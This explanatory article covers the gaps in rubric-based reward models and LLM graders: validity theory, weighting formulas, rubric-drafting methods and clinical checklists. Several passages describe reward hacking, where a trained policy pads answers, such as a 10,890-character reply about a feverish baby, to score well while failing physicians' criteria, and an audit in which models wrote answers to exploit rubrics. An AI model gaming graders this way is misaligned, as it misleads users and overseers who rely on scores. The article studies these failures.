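# Construct underrepresentation in rubric-based reward models and LLM grading

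## How rubric scores work and what it means for one to be too narrow

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them to score the answers their models write. A second language model, the grader, checks an answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number. That number is meant to measure a broader quality, such as how good a piece of medical advice is. Specialists in educational testing call such a quality a construct. When a measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, they call the problem construct underrepresentation.

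*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, records how a model trained on rubric scores answered the message "My baby has a fever." Training had raised the model's average score on long checklists of medical content, but this answer ran to 10,890 characters, perhaps 1,800 words, and failed both of the physician-written criteria that applied to the message. The researchers had kept those criteria out of training. One requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from acting on it. The other requires the answer to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or else to give advice for each likely situation.

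### Criteria, weights and the grader

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces rubrics to educational measurement and defines them as sets of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking. The finest-grained rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no statement, such as "lists concrete urgent warning signs" rather than the vaguer "gives safe advice". A developer can then see which points an answer missed, which a single mark out of ten doesn't show. But somebody has to decide in advance what the separate points are.

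*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored 3,474 answers to medical questions from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. The median answer had 12 criteria, and none had more than 48. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content that an answer should include and 12,218 described content that it should avoid. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received each criterion in a separate request, so it made about forty thousand decisions without judging any answer as a whole.

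The usual way to combine such decisions is a normalised weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not. Division by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics count on the same scale.

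The example below scores two invented answers against four real criteria to show the arithmetic. The criteria come from a training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pain follows a car accident | 8 | met | not met |
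| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | not met | met |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after a collision | 7 | met | not met |
| Score | 34 | 24/34 = 0.71 | 19/34 = 0.56 |

Answer A comfortably outscores answer B, although only B tells the patient which symptoms are dangerous. The warning signs carry the largest weight of the four criteria, but the formula lets points from the other criteria make up for missing them, which testing specialists call compensatory scoring. The full rubric for this prompt has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, so there the warning signs account for about 4 per cent of the score. A grader who applied the four criteria above literally would give a blank answer 0.26, because it avoids stating a single certain diagnosis.

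The weights are often rough. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion, then set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An answer that misses an essential criterion can therefore recover the entire loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one.

Papers also differ in how they score mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points for each mistake and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each mistake avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Suppose the car-accident rubric also had a penalty of 5 for recommending a needless scan, and answer A recommends none. It scores 0.71 by the first method and 0.74 by the second.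 The gap is small here but grows with the number of penalties, so scores from different papers can't be compared without checking the formulas.

### One number, two uses

Developers use rubric scores to train models and to compare finished ones. Training on the scores is a form of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers and receives a reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Many rubric studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade them.

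GRPO compares answers only within the group, so a criterion that all 16 answers meet or all 16 fail has no influence on what the policy learns. A quality that no criterion mentions has no direct influence either. If no criterion covers where the urgent advice appears, an answer loses no points for putting it below other material, and that material may well earn points.

The best-known medical rubric for comparing finished models is HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. In this use the score doesn't change the model, and a gap in the rubric misleads people who read the ranking. In training, a gap affects the model itself, because the policy has thousands of attempts to find whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call a rubric reward a proxy objective. The policy learns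 to pass the rubric as a particular grader applies it, which may not be what the rubric's author wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls.

### Why rubrics spread to tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run the code against tests. A reply to a worried parent can't be checked this way. One older substitute is a reward model that learns from human preferences between pairs of answers. It needs many pairs, and Gunjal and colleagues note that it tends to rely on length, formatting and the annotators' habits. Another substitute is to ask a language model to mark the answer from 1 to 10.

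Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubrics as a middle way and reduced the work of writing them by using a language model. For each of about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science, the model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. The best of the resulting policies scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on direct scores from 1 to 10. Some of this gain may come from learning to satisfy a rubric grader, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, was smaller, at up to 7 per cent, but it is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy such a grader.

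Chen and colleagues date the large-scale use of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026, and list applications in creative writing, legal judgment, emotional support, research reports and the work of software agents. Experts in these fields disagree about quality or struggle to put it into words, which makes it harder to know whether a list of criteria is complete.

### What a score can support

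*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. A score is at best an indicator of the construct, and validity concerns whether it is a good one. The standard modern account is Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which argues that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on them, not of the test itself.

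A benchmark can be valid for one claim without being valid for a broader one. The claim "Model A met more of the physicians' criteria on these 5,000 conversations than model B" follows almost directly from the scores, provided the grader is accurate. Concluding from the same scores that "Model A gives parents safer advice" also requires evidence that the criteria cover safety, that the conversations resemble what parents ask, and that the total reflects how good and bad advice combine. The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* adds that validity is a matter of degree and that evidence for it accumulates over time.

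Reliability is a narrower idea that concerns how much a score would change with a different sample of tasks, a different occasion or a different scorer. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric grading, gives the usual account that a measure must be reliable to be valid but can be reliable without being valid. A grader could give the fever answer the same score a hundred times while using a checklist that omits prominence and brevity. Published agreement figures therefore can't establish validity on their own. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues found that one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 92.1 per cent of medical criteria. This is reassuring about the grader but isn't evidence for or against the choice of criteria.

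### Too narrow, or mixed with something else

Messick names construct underrepresentation as the first of two main threats to validity. His discussion of school mathematics gives an example. The goal of the American standards of the time was "mathematical power", which includes the ability to communicate mathematical ideas as well as knowledge of mathematics. A test that scored only knowledge would be too narrow for that goal.

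Gunjal and colleagues give a clear example of a rubric that is too narrow for training a language model. They trained one policy using the same list of equally weighted, generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. It did worse than the policies trained with a separate rubric for each prompt. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and how answers to it commonly go wrong.

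Adding criteria to a rubric helps only up to a point. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether medical rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions containing hallucinated (invented) content. On HealthBench, the rubrics did this better for questions with more criteria, but the improvement levelled off as the number of criteria grew. The study concludes that additional criteria have to be useful for the distinction in question. For example, criteria that check only which topics an answer mentions will not expose an invented dose, however many there are.

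Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. A history test written in difficult prose marks weak readers down for their reading. *Unified validity and threats* gives the example of a word problem about a beach holiday, which may favour pupils who live near the coast. In rubric grading, the grader's biases can have the same effect, so that two equally good answers get different scores because different models wrote them. Chen and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which graders favoured answers from their own model family, even under fully objective criteria, and passed wrong answers at rates of up to 50 per cent.

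What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick calls deciding it "tricky and contentious". Communication skill, for example, contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a required part of a test of mathematical power. Similarly, a grader that prefers long answers adds irrelevant variance, but a rubric for advice to parents that ignores excessive length leaves out something that matters. Both faults may have raised the fever answer's score.

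Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) goes further, applying his concept to rubrics for creative work and arguing that any finite set of dimensions must in principle fall short, because a good story can succeed in ways that nobody anticipated. Chen and colleagues report a related proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true measure of quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's score. The proof does not show that the physicians' idea of good advice is such a measure. The argument that finite rubrics must fall short is stronger for fiction than for emergency advice, where experts can state much of what an answer must contain before they see it. People building a rubric can more usefully ask what it leaves out and how much that matters for the intended use.

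Older textbooks divided validity into separate kinds for content, for agreement with an outside criterion and for the construct, and *Autorubric* still presents it that way. Messick thought the division fragmented, since it let a test developer produce one kind of evidence and stop. He replaced it with a single concept that has six aspects. Applied to rubric scores, they come to this:

- Content: the tasks and criteria are relevant to the construct and cover all its important parts.
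- Substantive: the tasks call on the skills they are supposed to call on, and there is evidence that the model or person uses them.
- Structural: the rule for combining points matches the way the parts of the construct fit together.
- Generalisability: the score's meaning holds across other tasks, settings, occasions and graders.
- External: the score goes together with other measures of the same construct and stays distinct from measures of different ones.
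- Consequential: the effects of using the score are known, and any harm does not stem from a flaw in the measure.

### Where part of the construct can go missing

A score can be too narrow even when its list of criteria looks complete. The criteria, the rule that combines them, the grader or the choice of tasks can leave out part of the construct. The remedy depends on which of these caused the omission.

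When a rubric's criteria omit something, even a perfect grader cannot score it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observes that no criterion in its training rubrics forbade burying the decision under material the user had not requested. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that do not. If an answer scores higher under the rubric but the rubric-free judges rate it worse overall, the rubric has probably missed something. The comparison can only suggest an omission, because the rubric-free judges are also language models with their own preferences.

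A rubric can include the right criteria and still lose information when their scores are combined. In the car-accident example, the rubric includes the warning signs, but summing the scores lets answer A win without them. Messick raised the same point about Michael Kane's well-known analysis of a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions behind the use of the test, but not the total score, which allowed strength in some algebra skills to hide weakness in others. Researchers still dispute this point for language models. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict between rubric scores and overall judgements to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they were combined. This recovered part of the lost quality, but not all of it, so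 both explanations may be right.

Grader error also narrows a score, but less visibly, because the neglected requirement is still in the rubric. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name a danger sign and say what to do about it, and the grader gives credit for the name alone. The score then no longer measures whether the answer says what to do, just as if the rubric had left that out. How often graders give unwarranted credit varies a good deal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with the panel's majority, GPT-OSS-120B did so on 4.8 per cent of medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 10.3 per cent and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 37.1 per cent.

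The choice of tasks limits what an assessment can measure, and changing the rubric can't remove that limit. Messick asks for tasks that represent the whole domain, in proportion to their importance in it. He admits that this is difficult, because realistic tasks take a long time and an assessment that examines a few in depth covers little of the domain. Language model benchmarks often fall short in their choice of tasks and elsewhere. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 of them, found widespread gaps that undermine their construct validity. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges a similar limit in its medical experiments, which score single replies, while a real consultation goes back and forth. A model can earn credit in such a test for asking how old the baby is, but the test doesn't measure what the model would do with the answer.

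## Defining the quality and drafting criteria that cover it

Someone building a rubric score has to decide what the score is for before writing any criteria. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs to know which one gives better advice today. A developer who trains a model on the score also needs higher scores to keep meaning better advice as the model changes. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane, the testing specialist whose algebra placement study Messick discussed, sets out a way to make such claims explicit. He asks test developers to write down each step of reasoning from a performance to the decision based on it, and then to look for evidence for each step.

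### From an answer to a decision

Kane's chain usually has four steps, which a driving test illustrates. In the scoring step, the examiner turns forty minutes of driving into a mark. Generalisation is the assumption that the candidate would earn a similar mark on another route with another examiner. Extrapolation is the further assumption that the mark indicates how the candidate will drive alone, at night or in the rain. The last step is the decision whether to issue a licence. The table below applies the same steps to a rubric reward for medical advice.

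| Step | What the developer has to assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The number reflects how good this answer is | The grader credits a warning sign that the answer never names, or no criterion asks for one |
| Generalisation | The policy would score about as well on similar prompts and with another competent grader | Most of the prompts concern adults, and the policy does worse on babies |
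| Extrapolation | Higher-scoring answers are more help to the people who ask | Parents give up before they reach the urgent advice |
| Decision | Rewarding high scores will produce a better adviser | Training finds answers that score well for reasons the rubric's author never considered |

The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and evidence for one step does not support the others. For example, a grader's agreement with stronger models supports part of the scoring step but does not show whether the prompts resemble what parents ask.

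Construct underrepresentation can arise in scoring, when the rubric lacks a criterion, or in extrapolation, when the rubric measures one thing well but the developer claims something broader. The developer can respond by adding what is missing or by narrowing the claim. For example, a developer who claims only that a chatbot tells parents the recommended facts about fever doesn't need a criterion for brevity. But the narrower claim gives little reason to use the score as a reward, because developers don't want a policy that mentions facts whether or not they help the parent.

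The decision step is also harder to defend for a reward than for a driving licence, because a driving test assesses how well candidates already drive, while a reward has to rank answers that no model has written yet.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as the specification of a measurement. They write the score of an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ as

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

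where $J$ is the grader and $r$ is the rubric. The same grader with a different rubric is a different measuring instrument. In their example, an answer about returning electronics invents a 60-day limit when the policy allows 30 days. A grader whose rubric asks for something "helpful, factual, and clear" may still give this fluent answer a high score. Their remedy is to edit the rubric, not to train a better model.

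An audit of rubrics from six sources checked whether the criteria were well formed, whether graders agreed, whether scores matched human preferences, and how easily an answer could score well while defeating a criterion's purpose. For the last check, one model wrote answers designed to exploit each criterion, and another model, which did not see the scores, judged whether each exploit was real.

No source of rubrics did best on every measure, and agreement between graders was a poor predictor of resistance to exploits. Auto-Rubric's rubrics had the lowest agreement, 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet let through the fewest exploits, 30 per cent. Rubrics from Inverse CAI reached 0.56 and let through 52 per cent. The exploit rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7 per cent of the exploits that the checking model reported.

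### Marking out the domain

After writing down the claim, the developer has to specify what it covers. People who write licensing exams start with a job analysis. For a nursing exam, they ask working nurses how often they perform each task and how much harm results if they do it badly, then use the answers to decide how much of the exam to give each task. The developer of a medical chatbot could take the frequencies from conversation logs and ask clinicians about the harm. Using frequency alone would give a rare emergency almost no weight in the rubric.

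The results go into a table of specifications, a grid that testers fill in before they write any questions. The rows are usually topics and the columns are kinds of skill. The invented example below is for advice about feverish children. Each cell shows how many criteria in the rubric's first draft cover that topic and skill.

| | Content to include | Content to avoid | How the answer delivers it |
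|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Finding out missing facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Care at home | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The grid shows an empty row and an empty cell at the top right, where the two physician-written criteria that the fever answer failed would go. The same 19 criteria would look thorough in a plain list. But the grid can only show gaps along its own rows and columns, so a developer who didn't think to include a column for delivery would see a nearly full grid.

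Expert panels then judge whether each item belongs. C. H. Lawshe's *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975) gives the standard calculation. Each panellist rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If $n$ of the $N$ panellists call it essential, the content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 panellists call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Lawshe also published minimum values to guard against chance agreement. The minimum for a panel of ten is 0.62, so eight votes are just too few. If all ten panellists voted by coin toss, eight or more would call the item essential about 5.5 per cent of the time.

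Rubric builders could adopt this method almost unchanged, and it would help them remove criteria that only one author cared about. It can't reveal a missing criterion, because panellists vote only on the criteria they are shown. It can even favour a narrower rubric. Suppose a fever rubric has 12 criteria. Eleven have a ratio of 1, and the last, that the answer should ask the baby's age, has a ratio of 0.6. The average is 0.97. If the developer deletes the criterion about age, the average rises to 1, but the rubric now omits something that eight of ten physicians called essential. A panel can help with omissions only if someone also asks what is missing, preferably before the panellists see the list and it influences their answers.

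### Why the list stays incomplete

Even a good panel will leave out some criteria, partly because experts know more than they can state. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment, observed in 1989 that experienced teachers attend to a few criteria and hold many others in reserve. For example, a marker may not think about tone until they read an essay whose tone is badly wrong.

Sadler developed this into an argument against preset criteria in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). Work that strikes markers as excellent sometimes earns ordinary marks on the separate criteria, and the reverse also happens. Markers also notice important features that no criterion mentions. They must then either ignore what they noticed or depart from the rules they announced to students. In Sadler's view, a fixed selection from the large pool of possible criteria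 can't replace a judgement of the whole work.

Defenders of rubrics reply that overall judgements vary from one marker to the next, and that students who can't see the standards have to guess them. The evidence supports them on consistency. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic and markers also get examples or training. It did not find that rubrics by themselves make judgements more valid. Sadler's complaint is about validity, so more consistent scoring doesn't resolve it.

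Fairness and consistency are both reasons to fix a public ranking's criteria in advance, but only consistency gives a developer reason to confine a language model's reward to such criteria. Companies whose products are ranked can fairly ask what standard the ranking applies, while a policy in training has no such claim. Consistency still matters because GRPO compares answers within a group, so erratic scores would train the policy on accidental differences.

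The wish for consistency also affects which criteria people write. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them from smart glasses. A language model drafts its criteria under instructions that require verbs such as "state" and "identify" and forbid "explain", "describe" and "discuss". Graders can decide more reliably whether an answer states a fact than whether it explains one well. The rule does little harm in GAMUT, which is meant to measure only factual completeness. In a rubric for teaching or medical advice, the same rule would exclude part of the construct before drafting began.

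Splitting a quality into single facts causes a different problem. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, any two or three good examples would do, but a checklist with one criterion per dish penalises an answer for each dish it leaves out. A checklist of single facts also can't penalise an answer that gives the right steps in the wrong order, or one that lists examples but misses the pattern they share.

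GAMUT's rubrics begin as structured outlines, which fixed rules convert into yes-or-no checks. If an outline lists seven acceptable dishes, the rules produce one important check for naming at least two of them and a less important check for each dish. For a process, they add a check on the order of the steps. A check of this kind could also require emergency advice to come before advice on home care.

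Chen and colleagues report that 98 per cent of GAMUT's questions need something beyond isolated facts, and conclude that a flat list would misjudge nearly all of them. That figure is too high because it includes lists in which every item is compulsory, and an ordinary checklist handles those well. A better estimate of the share a flat list would misjudge is the 86 per cent of questions with an open-ended list, though even that figure partly reflects the drafting model's instructions to look for such structures.

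Faults are harder still to list. A physician can write down most of what an answer about fever should contain, but not every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the resulting imbalance by having a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for what an answer should contain, including disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria for what it must avoid carried 8.6 per cent, even with checks of factual truth included. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. The rubrics for Google's AI Overviews were less lopsided, with about 30 per cent of criteria describing content to avoid, but that is a share of the number of criteria, not their weight.

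Nobody knows the right balance, so these figures don't prove that the rubrics are too narrow. They do show that a policy can gain far more by adding material than by removing errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that training moved answers in that direction. A rubric can also cover many faults with one broad criterion, such as "contains no false or misleading statement". But the grader must then know the truth about everything in the answer and make something close to the overall judgement that the checklist was meant to replace.

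### How well language models draft criteria

Physicians' time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how good such rubrics are with *RubricBench*, a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better. They kept pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, for example because the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers.

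The researchers then asked each model to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven models.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
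| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Models using their own rubrics did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Human rubrics raised most models' accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The difference was largest on safety questions, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25 per cent of the time with its own rubrics and 91 per cent with human ones, which specified when a response should be a refusal.

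Extra compute did not close the gap between models' own rubrics and human ones. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0 per cent with a full rubric it wrote itself.

Two cases show what the models missed. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't possible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and define a workable subset. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and full coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and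 so rewarded an answer that assumed 3 per cent. In both cases the missing criterion was whether the request made sense as written, much like the physicians' requirement that an answer about a feverish baby ask for missing facts.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones. Rubrics from five generation methods recovered between 26.3 and 53.8 per cent of the human criteria. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people have chosen, recovered the most, but 68.7 per cent of the criteria it generated matched nothing in the human rubric.

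The 27-point gap would probably be smaller on everyday pairs, because the researchers selected pairs on which superficial judges fail. Omissions explain only part of the gap, since the models also wrote more criteria that were strict but unnecessary. The human rubrics are also incomplete. Most have four to six items, and a senior reviewer who merged two annotators' drafts kept only what both supported. Like Lawshe's ratio, this procedure discards anything only one expert noticed, so some of the unmatched model criteria may be good. Still, the narrow reference makes the low recovery rate more worrying, because the models missed about half of even the essentials on which the annotators agreed.

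*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports a more hopeful result on a different kind of task, the checks lawyers make before a company buys another or signs a large contract. Its system reads the documents in several ways. One process goes through the contracts clause by clause, another follows each person or company across documents, and a third starts from stated facts and works out whether the report should mention them. Together they produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which on average included 87.6% of the criteria that senior practitioners had written. Each new way of reading added 6 to 10 percentage points to this coverage, whereas generating more candidates in the existing ways added at most 1.5.

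The system's 60 top-ranked criteria covered only 0.349 of the experts' criteria, although the best 60 in the same pool would have covered the full 0.876. The system ranks criteria higher when they resemble many others in the pool, so it tends to pick several versions of a common point and leave out a rare one, even if the rare one is important. The 53-point gap comes from this ranking rule, and a better rule might shrink it considerably. A single request to the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, recovered 0.782 of the experts' criteria, averaged over the three kinds of task.

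The study tested only four tasks that were not used in designing the system, and two of those were of the same kind. A language model from the same deployment decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions. The exact figures may well change, but a gap of this size appeared on all four tasks.

The two studies probably differ because their criteria have different sources. Many of the lawyers' criteria rest on facts in the documents, such as a total contract value of $43.2 million, so a patient search will find them. But no document states that an answer should admit when a request is impossible. The main difficulty for a developer with good source material is therefore choosing which criteria to include, while a developer who depends on experts' unspoken standards may miss a criterion because nobody has thought of it.

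### Drafting methods that look for missing criteria

Several newer methods start from a draft rubric and try to extend it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recursive rubric decomposition. A model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and has the model split it into finer ones. For example, "Gives advice about fever" might become separate criteria on temperature, fluids and warning signs. The method drops new criteria that repeat old ones, along with any that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

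The method rests on a bound on the probability of choosing the worse of two answers:

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. (The full version takes the worse of two such terms, one for each possible correct answer.) Adding a criterion that points the right way raises the numerator, but criteria that err together raise the denominator too. If all criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $m$ criteria provide only as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, twenty criteria are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above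 four.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric, 42.9 per cent with rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone, and 73.3 per cent with the full method. Most of the gain over the prompt-only rubrics came from showing the model sample answers, which alone raised accuracy to 66.8 per cent. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some criteria may simply record a correct solution that the stronger model found.

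The results on a large collection of human preferences are better evidence for decomposition itself. Rubrics written with sample answers scored 64.7 per cent on this collection, which was lower than GPT-4o's 67.1 per cent without any rubric. The full method scored 73.7 per cent.

Splitting criteria can't fix every omission, because it only works on criteria that somebody has already proposed. For example, splitting a criterion about home care can produce five criteria about home care, but not one about whether the urgent advice is easy to find.

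*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) addresses such omissions more directly. Its pipeline writes five draft rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then adds criteria in several ways. One is completeness probing, in which a model writes an answer that tries to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists what a high-quality answer would still need. A further step turns those points into new criteria. This procedure tests whether meeting every criterion is enough for a good answer, which neither a panel's votes nor a grader's accuracy can establish.

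The reviewer in this step looks only for missing information, so it has no reason to flag an answer whose advice is hard to find among too much other material. A companion step, negative probing, addresses this problem by generating deliberately bad answers with defects the rubric might not cover and having a reviewer identify those defects.

To measure the effect, the researchers scored eight models' answers with the generated rubrics and with expert-written rubrics, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings always matched. The average correlation over four benchmarks was 0.364 for the chosen draft. Negative probing raised it from 0.362 to 0.388, completeness probing to 0.395, and removing misleading criteria to 0.408. A second round raised it to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for recursive decomposition. Merging all five drafts gave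 0.402 but used 103 criteria on average, compared with Rubricon's 32.

Completeness probing thus contributed a small part of a modest total, and at a correlation of 0.428, the generated rubrics still often rank answers differently from the experts' rubrics. As rewards, they were somewhat more useful than rubrics from recursive decomposition. A small open model trained on them scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria for new HealthBench prompts, compared with 0.708 when trained on the recursive decomposition rubrics.

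Both methods also discard a criterion if the weak model's answers meet it clearly more often than the strong model's. This filter is sensible if the strong model is better in every respect, but it could remove the kind of criterion the methods most need. For example, if the strong model writes longer answers and so buries urgent advice more often, the filter would delete a criterion against burying it.

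Rubricon also removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy, which tends to eliminate criteria about faults. In one example, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The pipeline deleted a criterion against advice that could increase the danger, such as encouraging the friend to walk or run. A blank answer would pass this criterion, but without it the rubric doesn't directly penalise an answer that gives such advice. This trade-off arises because Rubricon uses only positive weights. A criterion that subtracted points for the fault would penalise the dangerous answer without rewarding a blank one.

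GAMUT's drafting process checks for a narrower kind of gap. After a model drafts a rubric, a second pass checks whether each criterion tests only one member of a larger group or one step of a longer procedure. If a criterion asks for one of a person's affiliations, for example, the pass marks the list as partial. The model is then instructed to research the question again from scratch and find the complete set, and it rebuilds the rubric from the old and new material. If a fever rubric mentions only a stiff neck, this search should find the other warning signs.

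This search for missing siblings suits constructs that consist largely of facts, and any developer with access to web search could copy it. Chen and colleagues found that a second round changed little, which could mean that the lists were nearly complete or only that the model could find nothing more. Determining which was true required human reviewers, who were hard to recruit. General annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team revised the rubrics instead. The team was trained to use the structured outline to spot missing items and misplaced steps.

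## Choosing between long checklists, decisive criteria and overall ratings

Searching for missing criteria usually makes a rubric longer, and a longer rubric can be a worse measure if minor criteria outweigh the few that matter most. Examiners who assess doctors faced this problem decades before anyone graded language models, and they have compared long checklists of everything a good doctor might do, short lists of the steps that decide a case, and overall ratings by experts.

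### Checklists and ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have tested practical skills since the 1970s with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students rotate through stations, often lasting 10 or 15 minutes each. At many stations they meet a simulated patient, usually an actor who presents the same case in the same way to every student. Markers can use a checklist to tick off specific actions, such as asking whether the pain spreads to the back, or give the whole performance an overall rating, for example on a scale from 1 to 10.

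Panels of experts usually choose the checklist items, which helps make marking consistent. But as *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out, the items often don't show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

The best-known evidence against checklists comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). In the study, 14 medical students, 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 experienced family physicians each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients. The experienced physicians received the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

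*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual explanation that checklists reward thoroughness, while experts are accurate without being thorough. An experienced doctor soon suspects a few diagnoses and skips questions that would not help choose between them.

Suppose a checklist for chest pain has 20 questions, 5 of which distinguish a heart attack from the other likely causes. A student who asks 14 questions, including 3 of those 5, scores 70 per cent. A physician who asks all 5 and only 4 others scores 45 per cent. If the checklist had only the 5 decisive questions, the physician would score 100 per cent and the student 60 per cent.

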